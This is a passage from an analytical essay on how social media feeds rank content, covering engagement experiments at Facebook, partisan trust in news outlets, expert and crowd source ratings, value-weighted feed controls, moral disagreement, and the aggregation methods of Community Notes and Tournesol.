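Meta has defended its treatment of politics as giving people what they ask for. Some independent evidence supports the claim that people want less political content. In a 2022 survey experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Twitter users' desire to see more tweets of a given type was 0.18 standard deviations lower when the tweets were political. Critics reply that Facebook gave up good changes when those changes reduced use of the site.

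Before an experiment in 2020, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The posts with the widest reach were more likely to be rated bad. For the experiment, engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the posts with the worst predicted ratings. Objectionable material became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The engineers then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable material in feeds than the first version had, but did not reduce sessions. Facebook approved this version.

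A spokesman said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but according to the summary, lost sessions were the motive for trying something else in this case. The critics have a weaker case on the post-election news boost, which Facebook had planned as an emergency measure. Even the employees who wanted to keep it did not know how it would affect use.

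Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. But adding measures of quality can keep more people in the long run. Facebook once used fewer of these measures to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most metrics and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active.

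Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. If Facebook and YouTube had relied on such short tests, Facebook would have removed its quality terms, YouTube would have kept promoting tabloid videos, and both would have lost users later. Nobody knows whether the sessions that Facebook lost by demoting "bad for the world" posts would also have come back, because its engineers changed the design instead of waiting.

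In the Facebook group, the terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show adverts. Users soon tire of both, as with Choc in the model of satisfaction, so the evidence gives only weak reason to expect the same commercial return from reports on the council's budget.

Surveys might identify content that people value more deeply, and several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this, but researchers at Meta have since published some. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that asked viewers of a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. A model learned to predict the answers. The ranking then added a fixed bonus to videos with a predicted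 chance of a positive answer above 0.76, and applied a penalty that grew as the chance fell below 0.38.

In a 14-day test reported by Bakhshi and colleagues, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, and "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. So a platform can reduce what annoys people without losing visits, at least for two weeks. They do not claim to have shown a longer benefit.

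Some viewers were asked about returning, and others were asked whether a video had been worth their time. Adding the answers about returning to a model that forecast who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding the answers about worth left it at 78%. A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention will therefore prefer the question about returning, and its survey will come to measure loyalty more than worth. Users' average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, but people also return for things they don't think are worth their time.

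The commercial argument supports removing material that users come to resent. A court report that few people open may never be commercially worth showing, even over two years, so a company needs another reason to include it in the feed. Cunningham and colleagues mention several reasons that already influence platforms, including pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, and the platforms' own ethical concerns.

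## Disagreement over which sources and values are good

Facebook's temporary boost for better journalism in November 2020 made CNN, the New York Times and NPR more visible. People disagree about whether this improved the feed. *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey by the non-partisan Pew Research Center, which asked 9,482 American adults about 30 news sources. Counting people who lean towards each party, 58% of Democrats trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it, while 21% of Republicans trusted it and 58% distrusted it. The pattern was reversed for Fox News, which 56% of Republicans trusted and 64% of Democrats distrusted.

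A newer poll, YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), had similar results. It measures net trust, the share of people who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. Net trust differed by 85 points between the parties for both CNN and Fox News. Only ten of the 48 outlets had positive net trust in both parties, among them the Weather Channel and several business titles, such as Forbes and the Wall Street Journal. Those two were also the only ones of Pew's 30 sources that both parties trusted more than they distrusted, as Bauder reported in *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources*. A platform that promoted only outlets trusted by both parties would have few to choose from, and its coverage would lean towards business and weather.

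The gap between the parties' trust in news changes quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) puts trust in national news at 73% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans, a gap of 23 points. The gap was 13 points in 2016 and 43 in 2021, though the wording of the question has changed. Republicans' trust rose from 40% in September 2024 to 53% the following March, around the time a Republican returned to the White House. Democrats' trust then fell from 81% to 69% in six months. The accuracy of the news probably did not change that much so quickly, so these surveys must partly measure how people feel about politics. The parties differ less on local news, which 81% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans trust.

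The most trusted news brands in Britain include the public broadcasters BBC, ITV News and Channel 4, although only 30% of people trust the news overall. Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026) warns that these scores add up personal opinions and do not measure how reliable a brand is. For example, in the past year the BBC admitted that a documentary had misleadingly edited a speech by Donald Trump, and its director general and head of news resigned, yet trust in individual brands hardly changed. People may have reasonably judged that one documentary is a tiny part of the BBC's output, or they may rarely revise their opinions of familiar brands.

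People also disagree along political lines about public broadcasters. In a survey of 48 countries, 37% of people thought public service news was good for society and 22% thought it was bad. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that opinions varied widely with ideology in Germany, Spain, the United States and the United Kingdom. According to the Reuters Institute, opinion was positive on balance in 18 countries and negative in five, which tended to be countries where few people trust any news.

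### How experts rate outlets

A source rating scores a news outlet's reliability or quality. Expert raters try to base it on stated criteria instead of general trust. NewsGuard, an American company, scores sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* reports that these include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. The paper follows a common practice of treating sites that score below 60 as unreliable. At Ad Fontes Media, at least three analysts, including one each from the left, right and centre, rate individual articles for reliability and bias. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, rates outlets on factual reporting and bias.

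*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, rescaled so that 0 is the worst score and 1 the best. The table below shows five of them. The fact-checkers' scores come from eight professionals who said how much they trusted each of 60 sites. The last column combines several organisations' lists of problematic sites. NewsGuard allows researchers to publish only a few of its scores.

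| Outlet | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Combined lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Common Dreams | Unpublished | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Correlations between pairs of sets of ratings ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on the relative quality of outlets. This is clearly right at the extremes, where no set rates Breitbart above the New York Times. But one rater scores Common Dreams, a left-wing site, well and another gives it almost zero.

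A correlation also measures agreement about the order of sites, while a platform usually needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.60, Fox News would pass under Ad Fontes and fail under the other four sets. The Chicago Tribune would fail only under the fact-checkers' ratings. The fact-checkers scored 80% of their sites below 0.60, compared with 29% for Ad Fontes. This is partly because 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were fake or "hyperpartisan", meaning they covered real events with an extreme slant. But 80% of 60 is 48, so at least eight of the 20 mainstream outlets must also have scored below 0.60.

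The six sets are also not fully independent. The Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had already rated low, so some of the agreement between the two is automatic. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would remain in any combination of their scores.

They combined the scores in this way for 11,520 sites. They first used a statistical model to fill in the missing scores, then calculated a weighted average, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation in the scores as possible (68%). Reuters scores 1.00, MSNBC 0.59, Fox News 0.53, Daily Kos 0.41 and Infowars 0.05. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* later extended the approach to 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries.

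This average includes the raters' scores for political bias as well as for accuracy, so an openly socialist or conservative magazine with scrupulous fact-checking can lose marks for its opinions. Some people would want that. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that both ordinary users and experts often consider a site's politics when judging its reliability. It criticises NewsGuard and Facebook for omitting politics, suggesting that they do so to appear neutral, and argues that the omission is a choice with consequences. This argument is fair, but a platform would do better to keep separate scores for politics and accuracy. If politics is part of the reliability score, nobody can use that score to check whether one side's outlets are less accurate.

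Experts may find it easier to agree about single claims than about whole outlets. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) describes a comparison of four fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, which generally reached the same verdicts. But an outlet could publish nothing false and still mislead its readers, for example by covering every crime committed by immigrants and no other crimes. Judging that outlet requires an opinion about what it should have covered.

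### Asking the public instead

In January 2018, about a week after announcing that it would prioritise "meaningful social interactions", Facebook said it would ask users which news sources they trusted and favour those with broad trust. Its survey had only two questions: whether people recognised a site and how much they trusted it.

The question about recognition matters because the ranking of outlets by trust can depend on whether people who don't know an outlet are counted. In Pew's survey, 21% of Republicans trusted CNN and 14% trusted the Tucker Carlson Network. But few Republicans had heard of Carlson's network, and only 6% distrusted it. Among Republicans who expressed an opinion, 70% trusted Carlson's network and 27% trusted CNN.

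In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), Pennycook and Rand asked ordinary Americans to rate their trust in 60 news sites: 20 mainstream, 22 hyperpartisan and 18 fake. Democrats trusted the mainstream outlets more than Republicans did, but both parties rated those outlets, as a group, well above the hyperpartisan and fake ones. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings closely followed those of eight fact-checkers who had rated the same sites.

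They also found that the ratings became much worse when they excluded people who did not know a site. Most fake sites are obscure, and people tend to distrust names they have never heard, which helps the crowd spot fakes. But this distrust lowers the ratings of honest new outlets too.

These results are better for Facebook's idea than the arguments over CNN and Fox News would suggest. Partisans can disagree strongly about the best-known outlets and still agree that these outlets are better than a site that invents stories. But telling a newspaper from a fake site is fairly easy. A platform choosing between two national newspapers would be relying on the ratings where the parties differ most.

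The participants also had little reason to lie, but if their answers determined which outlets millions of people saw, campaigners might organise to mark down their opponents. Nieman Lab says that crowds are generally reliable at separating good sites from bad, but that nobody has yet shown how well such ratings resist manipulation. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a paper on what people want platforms to do with misleading articles, says that partisans may ask for different action because their values differ or because they are answering strategically.

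### When a neutral rule affects one side more

A rule that ignores politics can still affect the two sides unequally, as Mosleh and co-authors argued in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024). After the 2020 election, Twitter had suspended conservative accounts much more often than liberal ones. The researchers found that the conservative accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. More suspensions on one side therefore do not prove that a company is biased.

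Suppose 5% of the links side A shares come from low-rated outlets, compared with 15% for side B. The platform demotes all such links and warns anyone whose last 20 links include four or more from low-rated outlets.

| Result of the same rule | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Links demoted, per 1,000 | 50 | 150 |
| Users warned, per 1,000 | 16 | 352 |

Side B shares three times as many low-rated links as side A, but 22 times as many of its users get a warning, because only users who reach a threshold are warned. A typical user on side A shares one such link in 20 and is far from the threshold, while a typical user on side B shares three in 20 and needs only one more to reach it. This calculation assumes that everyone on a side shares such links at the same rate, though in reality a few people would probably share most of them. An outsider who saw only the warnings could easily conclude that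 the platform had treated side B unfairly.

Part of the difference in sharing may come from the outlets available to each side. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) compared the NewsGuard scores of outlets linked on Twitter. In a random sample, the middle half of links to left-leaning outlets scored between 80 and 100, and the middle half of links to right-leaning outlets scored between 30 and 69.5. If people on both sides share news that suits them, and most low-quality outlets are on the right, people on the right will share more links to low-quality outlets without being any more careless. This pattern does not describe every user. *Partisan Asymmetries in Exposure to Misinformation* (2022) notes that most of the users it studied were political moderates, who helped to filter out misinformation.

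Critics reply that the standard itself may be biased, since journalists and fact-checkers may share a liberal outlook. The numbers above can't be used to test this objection. Suppose that only 5% of side B's links really come from unreliable outlets, as on side A, but biased raters wrongly rate reliable outlets as unreliable, and those outlets supply another 10% of the links. The table would look the same, so evidence about quality has to come from another source.

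Mosleh and co-authors therefore repeated their analysis with ratings by ordinary people, first giving Democrats and Republicans equal weight and then using Republicans alone. Conservative accounts still shared more links to low-rated sites, so liberal experts are unlikely to have created the whole difference. The results could still be slanted in other ways. Republicans may distrust a small conservative site only because they have never heard of it, and someone still had to decide which sites to include.

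The same problem arises when a platform promotes good outlets instead of penalising bad ones. Suppose 60 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones pass a quality test. If each outlet gets the same exposure, 75% of the promoted news comes from the left. If each side gets half, each right-leaning outlet gets three times as much exposure as a left-leaning one. The Add News ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge fixed equal shares for left and right. That choice is defensible, but it treats political balance as valuable in itself, which can't be established by measuring accuracy.

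### What people choose when given controls

A platform can let people choose the qualities they want in the posts they see, instead of choosing which outlets to promote. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension for X, also called Alexandria, that offers 78 values to choose from. The researchers collected 145 values from psychology and studies of social media, then removed those a program can't detect in a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that overlapped. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each chosen value, as 0, 1 or 2. These ratings are the signals in an ordinary ranking score, and users set their weights between −1 and 1.

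Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 users and ran an experiment with 257 others, who had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. Only 44 of them saw the full list, while the rest saw a shorter one. On average, both groups gave positive weights to cheerfulness, usefulness, quality, wisdom, honesty and accuracy, and negative weights to spam and "restraint".

Much of this apparently broad agreement is about words. A Democrat who watches CNN and a Republican who watches Fox News can both ask for honesty and accuracy, and each believe that the other's channel has neither. Nearly two-thirds of people in a German survey preferred news that doesn't promote an opinion, according to Leibniz-HBI's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing*, but they could still disagree about which news that is.

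The averages hide other disagreements. With the full list, only 23 of the 78 values had an average weight clearly different from zero. An average near zero could mean that nobody cared about a value, or that half the group wanted more of it and half wanted less, and 44 people are too few to say much about either. Many people moved "collectivism" and "adherence to norms" down. One of the 12 interviewees saw "obedient" on the list, thought of "trad wife" videos, which celebrate traditional roles for wives, and said "that's not for me". People who make and watch those videos might see the same word as a reason to move the videos up.

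The results also depended on which values people could choose from. People with a short list gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50. With all 78 values available, the average fell to 0.07, possibly because people chose more specific values such as compassion and broadmindedness instead. Some participants wanted values that were not on any list, including the accumulation of great wealth and "queerness". A platform's report of what its users value would therefore depend partly on which values it had offered them.

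*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller, more structured set of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values have similar motives and opposite values conflict. Caring and equality lie across from achievement and power, and tradition and security lie across from independent thought and novelty. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value. If one user gives caring a weight of 1 and another gives it −1, a post with a strong message of caring scores 6 for the first user and −6 for the second, so it can go to the top of one feed and the bottom of the other.

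In the first experiment, 141 people each saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one in X's order and one reordered to favour a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They picked out the reordered version 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and 62% if they had moved more than one. People who combine several values often can't tell the feed they asked for from X's own, and would have trouble noticing if a platform ignored their settings.

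Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with the values in their questionnaires. People's values therefore only roughly predict what they want to see. Someone may care a lot about personal security but not want to read about burglaries. The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. Posts about other people's welfare gained the most, followed by posts about independence and new experiences. Posts about tradition, security, wealth and status gained much less.

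These results come from Americans paid to take part in online studies, and the sliders could only reorder posts that X had already selected. Even so, the results show why average settings would be a poor target for everyone's feed. A feed built from these participants' average settings would suit a user who wants more posts about tolerance better than one who wants more about religious tradition.

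The labels are also uncertain. When several people scored the same post, each person's score differed from the average of the others by about 1.1 points on the seven-step scale. A post that attacks tradition gets 0 for tradition, the same as a post about a football match. A religious user who asks for more tradition can therefore use that slider to move hymns up, but not to move posts mocking hymns down.

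### What the disagreements are about

Suppose a protest march ends with broken shop windows, and two editors disagree about which report should come first. They may disagree about facts that more footage might settle, such as how many people marched or who started the violence. Or they may agree on the facts but disagree about whether the law the marchers oppose matters more than the damage to the shops. In that case both reports could be accurate, so fact-checking can't settle which should come first.

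Two editors might agree on which qualities are good but weigh them differently. Suppose a live video rates 5 for accuracy and 9 for speed, while a carefully checked report rates 9 for accuracy and 3 for speed. An editor who weighs the two qualities equally prefers the video, by 14 to 12, but one who counts accuracy double prefers the report, by 21 to 19. If both gave accuracy 1.5 times the weight of speed, they would agree that the items tie. Such disputes leave room for compromise because each editor already accepts that the other's concern is real.

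Finally, the editors may hold different moral standards. If one believes that breaking the law for a just cause can be right and the other believes it never is, they may disagree about whether to publish a sympathetic portrait of the window-breakers, even if they agree on every fact about the march.

People can agree on what a platform should show without sharing a standard, as they sometimes do with religious programming. A broadcast of a Sunday service contains few claims that a fact-checker could test, although a promise that prayer will cure cancer would be one. A believer may want the service in the feed because it is worship. An atheist may think the beliefs are false but support showing it to housebound people who would otherwise spend the morning alone. They agree on the broadcast for that audience, but probably not on a campaign to win new viewers. A Muslim or Hindu viewer may object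 that the platform promotes one faith's services and not others'. The platform can address this dispute about fairness without deciding which religion is true.

Arguments about sexual content for young people often mix several kinds of disagreement. For example, a video for 14-year-olds might explain contraception and include same-sex couples. An opponent may say that such videos encourage earlier sex, and a supporter may say that they prevent infections. Researchers can study both claims. But if the opponent would still object after a study found no such effect, or the supporter would still approve after a study found no fewer infections, the dispute is about something else, such as whether same-sex relationships are acceptable or whether parents should decide what their children learn.

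People who agree on moral standards can still disagree about how to weigh a parent's authority against the needs of a child who can't ask questions at home. Some of the conflict may also come from how content is categorised. A classifier that labels both a health lesson and pornography as "sexual content" creates a dispute between people who might otherwise agree to show the first and hide the second.

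A platform can respond better to a dispute if it knows what the dispute is about. If people disagree about facts, it can look for evidence. If they disagree about which of two reports is more important, it can show both. If they agree on what is good but weigh those goods differently, it can publish the weights and let people argue about them. None of these responses settles a conflict of moral standards, but they all help to show how much of the dispute is moral.

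### Does disagreement show that no answer is correct?

People have argued about religion, obedience and sex for centuries, and better information has not led them to agree. Whether this disagreement means that no answer is correct is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true.

J. L. Mackie gave a well-known version of the argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Moral codes vary greatly between societies. This could be because there are objective moral facts that most societies perceive badly, or because people's codes reflect how they live. On the second explanation, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not the other way round. Mackie thought this explanation much more plausible. He concluded that there are no objective values, and that ordinary moral claims are false because they assume there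 are.

Relativists take a less drastic view of the same variation. Gilbert Harman argued that moral claims can be true, but only relative to a moral framework. He compared them to claims about motion. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and it makes no sense to ask which speed is the real one.

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, reply that disagreement alone proves little. Geologists argued for decades about whether continents move, even though there was a correct answer all along. Realists such as David Brink add that many moral disputes stem from disagreements about facts, self-interest or poor reasoning. The surveys of trust in news fit this account. When a party's trust in journalism rises by 13 points around a change of president, its members' standards for good journalism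 probably haven't changed.

The relativist can answer that geologists knew what kind of evidence would settle their dispute. Nobody has described what evidence would settle whether obedience is a virtue. Realists point to the near-universal rejection of slavery as a sign that moral views can converge on the truth, but their critics can explain that convergence by political and economic change. Realists can also reply that philosophers have long disagreed about relativism itself, so if persistent disagreement showed that a question has no correct answer, there would be no correct answer about relativism either.

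The argument from disagreement therefore fails as a proof, but it does give people a reason to be less confident, especially when their opponents are as well informed and careful as they are. Agreement calls for similar caution, because the participants who moved cheerfulness and honesty up may have recognised something good, or they may have given similar answers because they live in the same country.

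Expressivists reject the assumption, shared by realists and relativists, that moral claims mainly describe something. In their view, a person who calls a programme good is expressing approval of it. Charles Stevenson, an early defender of such a view, distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two friends choosing a restaurant may agree about the food, the prices and the band, and still disagree because one wants music and the other wants quiet. Neither has made a mistake, but they can't both have what they want if they eat together. Simon Blackburn later argued that expressivists can still speak of moral truth and error, because people can criticise their own attitudes, for example as ignorant or inconsistent.

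For a relativist, a choice about what a feed should promote can be right only relative to some moral framework, so the platform has to ask whose framework applies. That is hard to answer for a teenager whose church, school and country have different standards. Relativism also doesn't imply that the platform should leave every group to its own customs. As Bernard Williams pointed out, a rule against interfering with other societies is itself a moral rule, and the relativist can't claim that it holds for everyone.

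For a moral realist, a recommender's target can be wrong even if every user approves of it, which is a reason to keep testing it against criticism and to make it easy to change. This doesn't entitle the company to impose its own opinion, because a correct answer can exist without the company knowing it. For an expressivist, choosing a target means taking a side. The company can still insist on true beliefs and consistency, but if people who meet both standards still disagree, it has to persuade them or reach a settlement with them.

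These views also bear on how engineers handle disagreement among the people who label posts. Suppose five people rate how good a post is for society, from 0 to 10, and give it 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. Engineers usually average the ratings, which gives 5.6. If the five had been estimating the size of a crowd, averaging would make sense, since their separate errors would tend to cancel out. Lin and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they combine expert ratings of news sites, and it works to the extent that the experts are all trying to measure the same thing, the sites' reliability.

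A realist can defend the average of moral ratings in the same way, if the raters make independent mistakes. A relativist may see two frameworks, with the post scoring 8 under one and 2 under the other. An expressivist sees three people in favour and two against, and a compromise of 5.6 that none of them supports. A post that all five people considered mediocre could have the same average, so a ranking system that stores only the average would treat the two posts alike.

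## Combining judgements from groups that disagree

An average rating depends on who rates. Suppose 90 people from one political camp and 10 from another rate a post from 0 to 1. If everyone in the larger camp rates it 1 and everyone in the smaller camp rates it 0, the average is 0.9. If the camps swapped sizes, the same opinions would average 0.1. People who rate things online are rarely a representative sample of a platform's users, and a small minority often does most of the rating. A platform that promotes the posts with the highest average ratings therefore favours the tastes of its most active group.

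### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-tested alternative is Community Notes, which X uses to correct misleading posts. Contributors write short notes, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X, then called Twitter, at first approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a threshold that one well-organised group could reach alone. In February 2022 it switched to a model that its staff describe in *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), named after the system's original title. The model predicts each rating as

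rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, and iᵤ, the rater intercept, measures how lenient the rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, iₙ, is the approval left after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, and only this term counts as shared approval.

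Software finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings, without any information about anyone's politics. Two raters end up with similar factors if they usually agree and factors of opposite sign if they usually disagree.

Suppose the 90 raters have a factor of +1, the 10 have a factor of −1, and μ and the rater intercepts are zero. The 90 rate note A at 1 and the 10 rate it at 0, so iₙ + fₙ = 1 and iₙ − fₙ = 0, which means note A's intercept and factor are both 0.5. Both groups rate note B at 0.8, so its intercept is 0.8 and its factor is zero.

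| Note | Rating from the 90 | Rating from the 10 | Average | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The average ranks A first, but the intercept ranks B first. In this simple case the intercept is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, so it would not change if the larger camp had 900 members.

Many real notes have ratings from only one side. If only the 90 had rated note A, any intercept and factor that added up to 1 would fit the ratings perfectly. The model selects one combination by penalising large values, which is called regularisation. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of an intercept but only 0.03 times the square of a factor, so the total penalty is smallest with an intercept of 0.17 and a factor of 0.83. The model therefore attributes approval from one side mostly to the note's viewpoint until people from the other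 side approve of it too.

X now publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. After allowing for leniency and viewpoint, a note with 10 ratings therefore needs average support of 0.76 to reach the intercept threshold, while a note with 100 needs 0.44.

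### Accurate notes, but few and late

In a Twitter survey from December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the old 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the new type of model, the figure was 41% in that survey and 26% in a later one. Twitter's own staff ran these surveys, but outside studies also find that published notes are usually accurate. Laprevotte cites one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cautions that notes often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, so they are partly a way of distributing that work.

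*Fact-check?* (2026) provides a broader check, covering about 19,000 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Its figures imply that a published note flagged about 7% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Over a third of the notes on "true" posts dealt with framing, context or details without disputing the main claim. Grok makes mistakes too, but these figures suggest that missing notes are a bigger problem than wrong ones.

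There is less evidence that the switch in 2022 made the notes better. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) had ten people judge 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after it. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

Most notes never appear in public. In a study of 1.8 million notes, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that 11.5% reached agreement on publication. The rate depends heavily on the subject, as Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) show in *Two Fault Lines*, which covers 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings each:

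| Subject | Share of notes published | Average distance from the political centre |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 |

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard identified dozens of posts on X that made false claims about the elections, and 93.1% of them had no Community Note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), by Renée DiResta, a researcher who has built an AI program that writes notes, gives an example. Influencers claimed that changes in the vote totals on the Associated Press website proved fraud in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The news agency, the governor and law enforcement disputed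 this. Both people and AI programs wrote corrections, but none got enough agreement to appear.

Meta has adopted a similar system, and publishes only 6% of proposed notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, checked posts that the news agency AFP had debunked, and found notes on only 3.0% of those on Instagram, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did through its former American fact-checking programme. Both claims can be true, because volunteers may be correcting different posts from those professionals would choose.

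Published notes also arrive late. Estimates of the average delay range from 26 hours to 65.7 hours (the latter from Razuvayevskaya and colleagues). Half of a typical post's reposts come within about six hours. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts and compared each post that received a note with a blend of similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by 46.1% after the note appeared, but by 11.6% over the post's whole life. The two figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note arrived.

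Other results conflict. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), one research team first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, then found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Notes may greatly slow the spread of the few posts that get them but hardly affect total engagement with misinformation.

### From notes to whole feeds

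Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, extend the idea beyond notes to systems that build understanding and trust across divides, including recommenders, online consultations and discussions led by a human facilitator. They treat all of these as ways of allocating attention. A feed does this through bridging-based ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree.

The Community Notes equation was already common in recommender systems, which use it for the opposite purpose. An ordinary recommender keeps the product fᵤ × fₙ because it helps to predict what a particular user will like. Community Notes discards it. A feed could keep part of it:

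score = iₙ + m × fᵤ × fₙ

With m = 1 the feed is ordered entirely by each user's viewpoint, and with m = 0 everyone gets the same order. If notes A and B were posts, a user in the larger camp would see A first only if m were above 0.6, while a user in the smaller camp would see B first at any value of m. By choosing m, the designer decides how much weight to give personal taste relative to common ground.

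Feeds are harder to rank this way because nobody asks readers whether each post is helpful. A like can mean agreement, amusement or loyalty to a friend, and a new post has no likes. Stray and colleagues tested a ranker, Diverse Approval, that avoided both problems by having a language model predict what Republicans and Democrats would value. But these predictions may not match the two groups' actual judgements.

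Designers also have to decide how to combine the groups' approval. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, uses both the Community Notes model and a simpler rule called max-min agreement. Max-min ranks each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose one statement has 100% approval in one group and 40% in the other, and a second has 65% in both. Averaging the two rates ranks the first statement higher, by 70% to 65%, while max-min ranks the second higher, by 65% to 40%. The choice depends on whether high approval in one group should make up for low approval in another.

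### Tournesol: comparing videos in pairs

Tournesol, a non-profit project that recommends YouTube videos, asks contributors which of two videos more people should see. They move a slider towards that video, from 0 for a tie to 10 for the strongest preference. They can also compare the videos on qualities such as reliability and clarity. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues explain in *Solidago* (2024) how the project combines the answers.

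The software first estimates a separate set of scores for each contributor. If two videos' scores differ by d, it expects the slider to be at

10 × (coth d − 1/d)

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. The result starts at 0 and approaches 10 as the gap grows. A gap of 1 gives 3.1, a gap of 2 gives 5.4 and a gap of 3 gives 6.7. Suppose a contributor prefers video A to video B by 3.1, and B to video C by 5.4. The scores for A and C then differ by about 3, although the contributor has never compared them. The software also pulls scores slightly towards zero, which this example ignores.

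Some contributors push the slider to the end for small differences, so the next step puts everybody's scores on a similar scale. The software then finds the combined score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ w|z − x|

where x is a contributor's score for the video and w is that contributor's voting weight. The sum alone would give a weighted median. The extra term pulls the result towards zero, and L determines how much any contributor can overcome that pull. Adding a contributor with weight w can change the result by at most L × w, however extreme the score.

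Suppose L is 0.1 and every contributor has a weight of 1. If nine contributors give a video 0.5 and a tenth gives it 100, the average is 10.45, but Tournesol's method returns 0.5. Because the method limits the influence of a few contributors, new videos also rise slowly. If five contributors all give a video 10, its combined score is only 0.5, and 50 contributors would have to give it 10 for the score to reach 5.

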